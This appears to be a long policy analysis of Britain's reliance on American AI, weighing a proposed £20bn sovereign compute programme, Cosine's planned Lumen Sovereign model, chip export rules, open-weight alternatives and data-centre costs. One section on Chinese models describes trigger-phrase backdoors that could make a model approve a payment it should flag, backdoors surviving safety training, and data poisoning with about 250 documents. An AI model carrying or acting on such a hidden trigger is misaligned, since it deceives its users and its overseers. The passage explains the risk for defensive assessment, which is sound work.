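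Britain's alliance with the United States gave it no protection in June, though it might in other circumstances. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that put the most advanced closed models under export control and gave eighteen close allies, including Britain, preferential access. The Trump administration cancelled the rule before its main obligations took effect. The June order made no exception for allies, and according to the Social Cyber Institute, Washington didn't consult even the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. Allies seem to get better treatment when American officials have months to write a rule than when they act in a hurry.

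### Four ways for access to fail

A government order is only one way Britain could lose access, and the letter's programme would help with some much more than others.

**Government orders.** British compute, with a model that can run on it, would directly address the risk from government orders, provided the machines weren't also subject to American law. An informal request can have much the same effect as an order. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners because the US government had asked it to. China could also restrict its companies' future models, which matters to anyone counting on Chinese open-weight models as a backup.

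Britain can lose access to foreign AI because a supplier decides to withdraw. In spring 2026 OpenEvidence, an app that gives doctors clinical information, left both Britain and the EU over compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to Telecare Aware's *TTA's Royal Visit Week* (2026). British doctors lost the app even though the Act is not British law. More compute in Britain wouldn't have brought it back. Funding for British models might help, but only if a British company then built an equally good medical product. A longer notice period in the contract would have been cheaper.

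Anthropic later declined to give British government testers early access to another model, Mythos 5.1. British officials fear a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called the news "just the start of what is to come". The episode is weak evidence that banks or hospitals would lose a product they pay for, because testers are not ordinary customers. Britain could also lose access if a supplier ran out of money. Woodward and Rogoyski regard the leading AI companies as commercially fragile because they borrow and spend far ahead of their earnings. They think a failing company would probably find a buyer, which might then charge more.

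**Technical outages.** On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted companies around the world. Customers of Lloyds and Halifax had trouble using their accounts, and the fault also affected the website of HMRC, the British tax authority. Key asks readers to recall such chaos and imagine it as deliberate policy. Outages are probably the most common failure and the shortest, usually lasting hours. The signatories' proposed rule against relying on a single stack would deal with them for a small part of the programme's cost.

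**Scarcity of compute.** There is no well-documented case of British customers losing a model because American companies had too few chips. Key takes the forecast that this could happen from *Europe 2031*, a report in which European researchers and investors predict that demand for AI will outgrow the supply of computing power. Milder rationing already exists. For a week after Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to pay extra. In a severe shortage, the letter's programme would be more useful than any rule or contract, because a country with its own chips can decide who uses them.

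The large sums in the letter would therefore mainly insure against a long government cut-off or a severe shortage, neither of which Britain has yet experienced. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, drew a more modest lesson from June. He said countries will have done something wrong if they "don't build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). A customer can do some of that just by signing a second contract, ideally with a supplier outside the United States.

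### How much Britain relies on American suppliers

The harm from a cut-off depends on how much British organisations have built on foreign AI, and they are building on it quickly. In June 2026, 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI, up from about 12% in 2023. Among businesses with more than 250 employees, the figure was 49%. *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026) reported these figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

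Only 12% of the businesses using AI had developed it themselves, while 43% bought external or ready-made software and 45% relied on free tools. The ONS didn't measure how much of this AI was foreign, but it noted that the leading model providers are American. A business that pays nothing has little claim to a notice period or to help with moving its data, so nearly half of the businesses using AI may have very weak protection if a supplier withdraws access.

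The government depends heavily on American cloud companies. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Chandler that 90% of the government's cloud spending goes to the big American providers, and cited multi-year deals worth over £400m with Amazon for HMRC and with Google for the Ministry of Defence. Boost would like that money to go to companies like Civo, so the 90% figure needs confirmation from someone with less to gain. It is at least plausible, because Microsoft and Amazon hold so much of the overall British cloud market.

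Relying on foreign cloud services is a different risk from relying on foreign AI. The June order covered two models, and Amazon could go on storing HMRC's records throughout. An order against cloud services would do far more damage, because a department can usually manage for a few weeks without a chatbot but not without its files. It would also be much more hostile, and the United States has never issued such an order against an ally.

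Nobody has published figures on how many hospitals, power companies or payment systems would stop working without an American AI model, though such figures matter most for critical services.

Mike Bracken, the founder of the government's website, GOV.UK, thinks dependence grows without anybody choosing it. He told Koopman that institutions lose sovereignty "one reasonable decision at a time". This fits the ONS figures well, since one business adopting a free tool adds almost nothing to the national risk. Bracken's warning is about how much Britain would lose in a cut-off, and does little to show that one is likely.

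George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, is more concerned with the cut-off itself. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told *The Guardian* in October that political and commercial pressures might leave Britain without access when it wanted it. He named defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare as areas that already use AI. Williamson used to run the government unit that builds equipment for the intelligence agencies, so he has probably thought harder than most about what happens when a supplier can't be trusted. The institute hopes to build smaller British models, and would benefit if ministers took his advice. But his demand is moderate. He said Britain shouldn't depend "solely" on systems that others can switch off, and needn't copy the leading companies.

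### The price of cutting off an ally

American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a good reason to resist orders like the one in June. The trade body that represents Amazon, Apple and Google wrote an open letter against that order, and so did more than 80 cyber security leaders. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that Microsoft has promised European customers it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services. The promise is of limited use in an emergency, because a court case can take months and Microsoft might have to obey the order in the meantime.

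Restricting access also harms the American government's interests. France cited the cut-off when it announced it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, according to Tom's Hardware. RUSI expects restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and that current American strategy has left the country's own AI economy fragile.

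Satellite navigation is the best precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Although it never cut off its European allies, the possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. Russia revived a system and China built another, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski use the example to warn Washington that unpredictable restrictions will make its friends build duplicates. In the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), they also recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with supplier governments. But Galileo is an awkward precedent for that advice because, as they acknowledge, such assurances are never fully credible.

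These costs make a long cut-off less likely, but they didn't prevent the short one. Officials who fear a cyber attack have to decide within days, and it is companies that then lose customers and revenue, over several years. Commercial pressure probably did more to end the order than to deter it. It would also have been weaker if only foreigners, or only Britons, had lost access.

One episode is too little to calculate a probability from, but Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and, for the government's testers, Mythos 5.1 were all restricted or delayed in 2026. Britain will very probably lose access to another new model, or have to wait for one, during the five years of the letter's programme, and will probably cope, as it did in June.

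An order that stopped Britain from using American models altogether is much less likely, though nobody can say with any confidence how much less. A chance of 0.5% a year would mean about one in forty over five years, while 5% a year would mean nearly one in four. If such a cut-off cost the country £20bn, the expected loss over five years would be between about £0.5bn and £4.5bn. Even at the higher probability, a programme that cost the taxpayer the full £20bn and prevented all of the harm would break even as insurance only if the cut-off did nearly £90bn of damage. The signatories' case therefore depends on the machines earning back most of their cost from customers who would use them even if the US government never issued another order.

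## Whether British computers and a British model would end the dependence

British computers protect against a cut-off only if they keep working during one. A bank that runs its fraud checks on a model in Bristol needs chips, servers, staff, electricity and the model itself. Foreign companies or governments have some control over most of these.

### New chips and installed chips

If the US banned the export of AI chips to Britain, the roughly 5,400 Nvidia chips in Bristol's Isambard-AI computer would keep working. An export ban stops sales but doesn't let anyone switch off chips already installed, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Some members of the US Congress have proposed making advanced chips report their location. British buyers have reason to watch that proposal closely, because a maker that can track a chip might later gain the power to disable it.

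If 5% of the chips failed each year during a ban and Britain had no spares, about 4,200 of the 5,400 would still work after five years. Spares could replace the failed chips but would not meet growth in demand, which would cause trouble sooner. If British organisations needed twice as much computing each year, a machine that met all their needs today would meet a quarter of them in two years, even if every chip still worked.

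Better software can get more out of the chips Britain already has, and no export rule can prevent that. Doubleword, a London start-up, works on running models more cheaply. In December it won a £2m government contract for an 18-month project to do this on British infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026). Its early work on Isambard-AI produced answers 90–95% below the cost of other leading providers, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. That figure compares Doubleword with its competitors, so it doesn't mean that Isambard-AI can now serve ten times as many people. But halving the chip time that each answer needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

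American export rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. An owner who wants to sell it or ship it to another country may need an American licence, so Britain couldn't count on lending chips to an ally in an emergency. The rules can also cover chips that no American company designed, if the factory used American tools or software. The United States used this power in 2020 to stop Taiwanese factories from making chips for Huawei. The rules could also cover the chips that ministers hope to buy from British start-ups.

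Few people who know the industry think Britain can end its dependence by making everything itself. The government's own science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, wrote in *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* that Britain is unlikely ever to catch up with the leaders through "a broad, generalist approach", and recommended concentrating on growing parts of the market. Kainos, one of the firms behind the letter, accepts in *What does Sovereign AI mean in a UK context?* that British data centres will use foreign chips for the foreseeable future, and that replacing them isn't practical in the long term either. It recommends "assured access" instead, which is sensible but well short of independence.

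A second American chip supplier would help Britain in a shortage, but not if the US government ordered companies to stop supplying it. Zenith, the public supercomputer in Cambridge, has AMD chips in Dell servers, and both companies are American. Open Rights Group's *Tech Giants and Giant slayers* (2026) considers RISC-V, an open standard for chip design that anybody can use without buying a licence. Britain would not need permission from the standard's owner, but somebody would still have to design a competitive AI chip and find a factory to make it.

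### Operators and the reach of American law

The university's centre runs the £225m Isambard-AI facility, according to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, so HPE couldn't shut it down. If HPE had to withdraw, losing its software updates would be a more urgent problem than losing its spare parts, because attackers can exploit a newly discovered flaw within days. The centre could disconnect the machine from the internet, but most of its users are elsewhere and would lose access.

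A foreign operator is a bigger risk, even when the data stay in Britain, because "control ultimately lies elsewhere", as GovNet's *Why the UK Public Sector Must Put Sovereignty at the Heart* puts it.

Choosing a British operator reduces the risk that data will be disclosed to American investigators but doesn't always remove it. The CLOUD Act, the American law on disclosing data held abroad, covers any provider within American jurisdiction, which can include a British company with a large business in the United States.

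A customer can encrypt its stored files and keep the key, so the operator can hand over only encrypted data. This works less well for AI, because the machine needs an unencrypted copy of a text, at least briefly, for the model to summarise it. Some newer chips keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, but the customer has to trust the chip's American designer. The simplest protection is for the customer to run the model on its own machines, as many defence contractors already do.

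Encryption doesn't help when the US government wants to stop a service. It would use export controls, as it did in June, or sanctions, as it did against the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. An American operator would have to obey. A British operator with American-made machines could keep them running, but it would also want to buy more chips next year. A threat to withhold those chips might persuade it to drop a customer even if no American law could force it to. Installed machines are therefore safest when their owner can manage without new ones for a while.

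Electricity is mostly a domestic problem. Britain imports gas and some power, but no foreign government can switch off the supply to a data centre in Bristol. A local power cut would stop a British model running there, but not an American model running in Virginia. Organisations that move their AI to Britain therefore need a second site or good generators, and they will also have to pay Britain's high energy prices.

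### Lumen Sovereign as a test case

Cosine makes the boldest claim to independence, saying Lumen Sovereign will operate with "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure". The company plans to train the model on Isambard-AI and let customers install it on their own servers, including air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks.

Besides the banks, telecoms companies and defence firms already mentioned, the coalition behind the model includes the consumer health company Haleon, the accountants PwC, the British arm of the French defence group Thales and the Alan Turing Institute, according to IT Brief UK's *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model* (2026). Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* reports that Vodafone Business joined in July. The members' memoranda give them a say in what the model should do, how secure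 it must be and who should oversee it.

Cosine plans to use about a third of its computing time for difficult software engineering and the rest for other sensitive work, such as attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses, investigating alerts about possible money laundering and coordinating clinical trials. These uses are well chosen because the records involved are often too sensitive to send to an American server.

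The claim of "zero dependence" is fair if infrastructure means the building where Cosine trains the model and the people who run it. Startups Magazine reported a broader claim, that Cosine could build and deploy a model with "no foreign dependency at any stage", which can't be right while every stage runs on American-designed chips from Taiwan. Pullen, Cosine's chief executive, said in an article on NVIDIA's blog that access to Isambard-AI "enables the project, full stop".

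Customers would need chips too. Cosine's existing coding model, Lumen Outpost, is a file of about 595 gigabytes, and the company's instructions are to run it across eight chips. Lumen Sovereign will have about as many parameters in total, so a bank that wants a private copy will probably need a similar server. The bank can use the model as a backup during an export ban only if it already has that server.

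In early December 2026 the model was still unfinished. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* called it "planned", with early access for coalition members in the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. In June the company was aiming to deploy it by the end of 2026, so the full launch has slipped by up to three months. In late November, Cosine's *Newsroom* listed no launch, but it listed a press article reporting that the company had about 30 employees and had raised $15m, nearly twice the amount reported in June. A short delay is normal for a project this difficult, but no department could yet buy the model, and outsiders had no published results by which to judge it.

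### From scratch, or from somebody else's model?

Press reports of the June announcement said that Cosine would train Lumen Sovereign from scratch on its own data. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* contrasted it with models "fine-tuned from existing open-source checkpoints". Fine-tuning means taking a saved copy of a trained model, called a checkpoint, and training it a little further on examples of a particular kind of work.

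Cosine's technical description doesn't fit that account. The company wrote that it would take a "known-good" design, "upcycle" it to a larger size and apply "continual pre-training". Upcycling normally means copying the trained numbers from one model into a bigger one and then training that further. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and continual pre-training extends it. Both steps start from a model that has already been trained, so Lumen Sovereign is probably built on an existing model, which Cosine doesn't name in either description.

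The starting model could be Cosine's own, or an American, European or Chinese one. Cosine has built on Chinese work before. *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27*, the page from which users download its Lumen Outpost model, describes the model as a fine-tuned version of Kimi-K2.6 and credits the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cosine trained it further to write tidier code and handle less common languages. This is a sensible way for a small company to make a good product, and Cosine is open about it. But a "British model" can evidently be a Chinese model that a British company has trained further.

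Starting from a foreign model wouldn't threaten anybody's access, because Moonshot can't take back a file that Cosine has already copied. But it would limit what British officials could learn about the model, because they could ask Cosine for every document it used in training but not for those the original developer used.

### What 500,000 GPU-hours can train

The size of Cosine's award also suggests that the company is starting from an existing model. Dividing 500,000 GPU-hours by 5,400 chips gives about 93 hours of the whole machine. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, but in practice they get perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. The whole award therefore comes to:

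500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations

Lumen Sovereign will be a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, or "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Cosine plans about a trillion parameters in total, with 49.2 billion active at a time. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 7 × 10^23 operations would be enough to train the model on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

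Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2, the ancestor of the model behind Lumen Outpost, on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than six times as many. Cosine must also use the same award for the later stages of training. If Lumen Sovereign were trained from scratch, it would be trained on far fewer tokens than its competitors. If it starts from a good existing model, 500,000 hours is enough to add a lot of knowledge of banking, defence software and clinical trials.

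Cosine's award doesn't seem to have grown. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing says each start-up can receive up to a million GPU-hours, and in June ministers doubled the total available to start-ups, but Cosine's published plan remains at 500,000. The table compares that budget with other training runs, using the same rule of thumb for Trinity Large and Kimi K2.

| Training run | Operations | Multiple of Cosine's award |
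|---|---|---|
| Cosine's award of 500,000 GPU-hours | 7 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Arcee's Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | about 2 |
| The maximum award of a million GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2 |
| Moonshot's original Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 × 10^24 | about 4 |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | about 700 |

Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to match the training of Grok 4, one of the leading models when it came out in July 2025, even if nobody else used the computer. This relies on an outside estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger. Cosine calls Lumen Sovereign a "frontier" model, but on this budget it can't be one in the usual sense unless most of its ability comes from another developer.

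Trinity Large is a more encouraging comparison. Arcee, a small American start-up, designed the model around what *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes as "limited time and compute availability". Only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active for each token, so Arcee had enough compute to train it on about 17 trillion tokens. A British company with the maximum award could do roughly the same. Britain already has enough public compute to train a decent general model from scratch, as long as the model is smaller than the one Cosine is planning.

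A smaller or more specialised model can still do a lot of the work the coalition has in mind. For example, a large bank gets thousands of money-laundering alerts, and most are false alarms. A model that sorts them has to know the bank's rules, read its records and explain its recommendation in the form an investigator expects, but it doesn't need to be good at unrelated subjects such as physics. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive work like this, and that their success will attract money for specialised versions.

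Specialised models have often disappointed, however, because the next general model overtakes them. *Small but mighty* (2026), by the law firm CMS, makes this point but adds that a company may get a more lasting advantage by fine-tuning a model for its own work rather than for its whole profession. If so, the coalition's private records may be worth more than Cosine's GPU-hours. Each bank could train its own copy on its past investigations, and an American developer would find that hard to match.

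### How far behind are the free alternatives?

A bank can download an open-weight model today instead of waiting for Cosine. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

Other estimates range from about two months to ten. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, using an index that combines many tests. The gap in scores is similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates a gap of about two to three and a half months in mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 tests, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

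The private tests are probably the better guide. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score better on them than it would on new ones. A bank's own work resembles a private test because no developer has seen it. The bank should expect a gap somewhat larger than three months and measure it on its own tasks before deciding.

The bank could tolerate even an eight-month gap in a backup, because it would fall back to roughly the models of early spring 2026, which were already good at reading documents and writing code. Cyber security is again the exception, as open models lag further behind there than on Epoch AI's general index, according to its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Open models are improving, though. In tests described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3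 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A defender could use the same ability to decide which fixes to install first.

The free models set a high standard for Lumen Sovereign. Cosine has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of foreign AI, but its customers will compare Lumen Sovereign with the latest Kimi, which is free to download. Unless Lumen Sovereign does better on their own work, they will need another reason to choose it, most likely security.

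### The security case against Chinese models

The most common worry about Chinese models, that they will send British data to China, applies mostly to apps and online services. A downloaded model is a file of numbers and can't send anything by itself, but the program that runs it can, so the user should control that program's connections. Some models also come with their own code. Cosine's instructions for Lumen Outpost, for example, set the user's software to trust the code supplied with the model. This is normal practice, but a ministry would be taking an unnecessary risk if its security team didn't read that code before running it.

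A hidden backdoor is harder to rule out. The developer could train a model to behave well except when it sees a particular phrase, which could make it approve a payment it should have flagged, for example. Testers are unlikely to guess the phrase. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that one they had planted could survive safety training. Nobody has publicly shown that a leading Chinese model contains a deliberate backdoor, but that gives a defence ministry little assurance that none does.

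British models can have the same weakness. In a joint study with Anthropic and the Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute used Isambard-AI to examine how outsiders can poison training data. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text the researchers included. Any company that trains on text from the web could pick up such documents without knowing it. Cosine can reduce the danger by choosing its data carefully, but it has no control over the data used to train the model it starts from.

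Flaws don't have to be deliberate, either. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. Training the model to avoid political topics may have affected its coding. Even a British defence contractor that never mentioned Tibet couldn't know in advance which other subjects might make the code less secure.

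These risks matter much less for a hospital that uses the model offline to draft letters than for a defence contractor that uses it to write software for a ship.

Organisations that rule out Chinese models have other choices. In December Amazon announced Ergo, which it reportedly built from scratch in 11 months (Alois, 2026, *Amazon Announces New AI Model For Software, Worklows*). Raschka ranks it as the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the best closed ones. The US government could stop Amazon from releasing another version, but it would struggle to recover the copies already in Britain. The British government is also paying for open-source developers to use public computers (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). British open models may therefore improve too.

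An organisation needs people who can test whichever model it chooses. An article published by the trade body techUK argues that a defence user who can't find out how a model fails must rely on the vendor, and that this "is not sovereignty". The same applies to British and Chinese vendors. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge would go further and give the state the right to audit the hundreds of AI systems in hospitals, welfare offices and councils, including their training data. Chinese developers rarely publish their training data, but Cosine could agree to such an audit by contract, which may be the best reason for a department to choose it.

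### What a British model would add

Most of the protection comes from keeping a copy of the model on a British-run machine, whether the model is British, Chinese or American. The table shows what would happen to a user in each case.

| Event | American model over the internet | Chinese open-weight model on a British-run machine | Lumen Sovereign on a British-run machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer or its government withdraws the model | Service stops | Installed copy keeps working, but new versions may stop | Installed copy keeps working, and new versions depend on Cosine |
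| US investigators demand the user's data | The developer may have to hand them over | Usually no American company has them | Usually no American company has them |
| The US bans chip exports to Britain | Service continues | Service continues but can't grow for long | Service continues but can't grow for long |
| The user suspects a hidden flaw | The user can test only the answers | The user can examine the model but rarely its training data | The user can examine the model and, if Cosine agrees, its own training data |
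| Power fails at the British site | Service continues | Service stops without a backup | Service stops without a backup |

On this comparison, users of an open-weight model still depend on a foreign developer for new versions, while users of a British model would depend on Cosine, a company of about 30 people. Cosine could fail, or a foreign company could try to buy it. Ministers can block a sale under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but they can't ensure that Cosine succeeds. Customers should therefore insist on a permanent right to use the model and a copy of everything another developer would need to maintain it.

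A British model also reduces the risk of hidden flaws, though how much depends on where Cosine's starting model came from. It leaves Britain as dependent as before on American chip designers, Taiwanese factories and American export rules.

A tested open-weight model on British-run machines gives a hospital or high-street bank nearly all the protection of Lumen Sovereign, and it is available now. Defence and intelligence users have a better case for paying extra because they can't accept a model with an unknown history. There are few of them, and they need a trustworthy model more than the most capable one, so their needs could justify a modest, specialised British programme but not an attempt to match the best American models.

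## What £20bn would buy

The letter's programme comes to £4bn a year of public and private money for five years. Data centre companies measure their sites by how much electricity each can draw, so the sum is easiest to judge in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power station.

### From pounds to gigawatts

Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates the cost of a data centre by pricing each part. Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese report on the firm's October note, gives $39.5bn for a 1 GW site filled with Nvidia's newest systems, called Vera Rubin. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, £20bn is $27bn, so:

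$27bn ÷ $39.5bn per GW ≈ 0.68 GW

If the programme divided its money as Bernstein's model does, it would spend:

- £13.6bn on servers, including the chips and the network that connects them;
- £2.3bn on land and buildings;
- £1.6bn on power equipment;
- £0.9bn on cooling;
- £1.6bn on other mechanical and electrical equipment.

That would buy about 175,000 chips, 32 times as many as Isambard-AI has, and each would be much faster than Isambard's.

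AMD's systems would cost less, at $35.7bn per GW. Bernstein's June figure for Vera Rubin was much higher, at $47.3bn, mainly because the firm expected memory to cost more. Foxconn, which builds servers, also put the cost at up to $47bn (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). But Foxconn's chairman cited the same number of racks at the same price as Bernstein's June note, so this is probably the same estimate. Nvidia gave a figure of $50–60bn in 2025 (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025), though Bernstein thought this figure was for later, more expensive chips.

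| Estimate | Cost per GW | What £20bn would build |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, October 2026, AMD systems | $35.7bn | 0.76 GW |
| Bernstein, October 2026, Nvidia Vera Rubin | $39.5bn | 0.68 GW |
| Bernstein, June 2026, Nvidia Vera Rubin | $47.3bn | 0.57 GW |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60bn | 0.45–0.54 GW |

Published cost figures differ partly because a gigawatt can refer to the power for the servers alone or for the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44bn per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30bn per gigawatt of whole-site power. Bernstein's figure uses whole-site power, as do the calculations below unless they mention server power.

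The table's figures are also based on spending all the money on construction. If the £20bn also had to cover three years of electricity at British prices, the central figure would fall from 0.68 GW to about 0.56 GW. A reasonable range is therefore 0.5 to 0.75 GW.

### Ageing chips and running costs

Servers make up about two thirds of the cost and are written off long before the building is. According to Eastmoney, Google writes off its machines over six years, Amazon over five, Meta over four to five and Microsoft over two to six. The machines still work after that, but newer ones do more for the same money. In *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, 卜 reports Bernstein's estimate that a Vera Rubin rack has 3.5 times the computing speed of the previous generation. It costs about 1.8 times as much, so the price of a given amount of computing has nearly halved in one generation.

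Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a large American data centre costs $8.5bn a year per gigawatt of server power, including replacement servers and the return that investors expect. This rises to about $13bn if the servers last only three years and falls to $7bn if they last seven. A 0.68 GW site has about 0.6 GW of server power, so it would cost about £3.7bn a year at American electricity prices.

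This is close to the £4bn a year in the letter, so the programme would pay for one large site for as long as the money continued. If the money stopped after five years, Britain would own a good building with a good grid connection and many machines nearly due for replacement. The signatories want a ten-year strategy but have asked for only five years of funding. By these figures, the second five years would cost the government about as much as the first unless customers paid.

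Electricity makes up more of a data centre's cost in Britain than in most published models. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), cites a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. Four times the US price in Epoch AI's model is about 25p per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a 0.68 GW site running constantly at full power would use about £1.5bn of electricity a year, compared with less than £0.4bn in the United States.

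The government offers electricity discounts in AI Growth Zones where the local grid has more power than it can send elsewhere. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the discounts for a 500 MW data centre as £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Even the Scottish discount cuts a price of 25p per kilowatt-hour by only about a tenth. A private investor choosing between Scotland and Texas on cost alone would still choose Texas, which is one reason a site under British control might need a subsidy.

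### How the programme compares with the 6 GW estimate

In HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), ministers estimate that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030 to protect the national interest. At the costs above, £20bn would build between a twelfth and an eighth of that. Building all 6 GW, including chips, would cost roughly £160bn to £210bn.

Clark and colleagues report that Britain now has about 2 GW of data centre capacity. That figure includes every kind of data centre. Many of them store files and run websites, and buildings designed for this often lack the power and cooling that racks of AI chips need. The shortfall in AI capacity could therefore be nearly the whole 6 GW, rather than the 4 GW left after subtracting existing capacity.

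The Treasury gives no calculation for its estimate. One of its stated aims is that Britain should "remain in the conversation internationally", which can't be converted into a number of chips. The estimate also covers capacity that anyone might build in Britain, including American cloud companies, whereas the letter is about capacity under British control. A programme that built 0.7 GW could be much too small for the Treasury's purpose but more than enough for the letter's.

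Private companies would have to pay for most of the 6 GW, but it is hard to say how much they have pledged to build because it is unclear whether the investment figures include chips. The £28bn of confirmed private investment in AI Growth Zones would build about 1 GW if it includes chips. If it covers only land, buildings, power and cooling, it would provide for about 3 GW, and tenants would spend about £60bn more on their own chips. Similarly, a £10bn campus planned at Blyth in Northumberland could provide a third of a gigawatt or a full gigawatt, depending on what the £10bn includes. Ministers hope the zones will eventually attract up to £100bn, according to Mondaq, but it is also unclear what that figure would cover.

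### What other countries and companies are spending

The largest American companies spend far more. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five data centres of at least 1 GW, each run by a different company, were due to open in the United States in 2026. Each would be bigger than everything the letter's £20bn could build. Epoch AI expects one Microsoft site, Fairwater, to cost more than $100bn when complete, nearly four times the letter's total.

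Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June forecast that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow the difference, but investors may not always lend so freely. If they stop, the price of computing could rise as construction slows, or fall as struggling companies sell off machines.

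The European Union is a fairer comparison for a government programme. It plans to build seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, for about €30bn, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (November 2026). That is about £26bn, enough to build 0.9 GW for 27 countries at Bernstein's central price. Canada, a middle power with similar worries about the United States, set aside C$2bn over five years for AI computing in its 2024 budget. The table compares these sums on the same basis, assuming the EU also spends its money over five years.

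| Programme | Total | Per year | Per resident per year | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter's programme | £20bn over five years | £4bn | £58 | Public and private |
| EU gigafactories | €30bn (£26bn) | £5.2bn | £12 | Public and private |
| Canada's 2024 compute budget | C$2bn (£1.1bn) over five years | £0.2bn | £5 | Public |
| American companies' AI infrastructure | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | At least £148bn | At least £435 | Private |

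In the last row, "hundreds of billions" is taken to mean at least $200bn. The phrase comes from The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution*, an open letter to EU leaders from 59 founders, other business figures and scientists, published on 15 October 2026.

The British signatories want nearly five times as much per resident as the EU plans to spend on gigafactories, though the real gap is smaller because some EU countries also have their own programmes. The Canadian figure covers only public money, and the public share of the British programme could be as low as £5bn under co-investment. Even that would be nearly three times Canada's spending per resident. Britain would still be tiny beside Microsoft, but the signatories are asking it to do more than keep up with its peers.

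The European signatories made the same complaint about scale, writing that "we cannot win a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets." They name no sum in their chapter on investment, but they want a dedicated share of the EU's 2028–34 budget, large enough to draw in several times as much private investment. Like the British signatories, they want governments to be anchor customers for home-grown technology, and would immediately redirect existing public IT budgets to European AI suppliers.

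Much of the rest of their letter is about obstacles that computing centres can't remove. They want one set of company rules across the EU, common treatment of employee share options, access to pension savings for growing companies, more open data and well-funded research institutes. This programme is broader than the British one, and some of it is cheaper. They also have a clearer reason for urgency, because the EU fixes its budget for seven years at a time, so money they don't win now may not be available until 2035.

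### Why money may not be the tightest limit

American companies build data centres quickly once they have a site and power. In Epoch AI's sample, reaching 1 GW took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Having the money ready on the first day would not speed up a British project that has to wait fifteen years for a grid connection.

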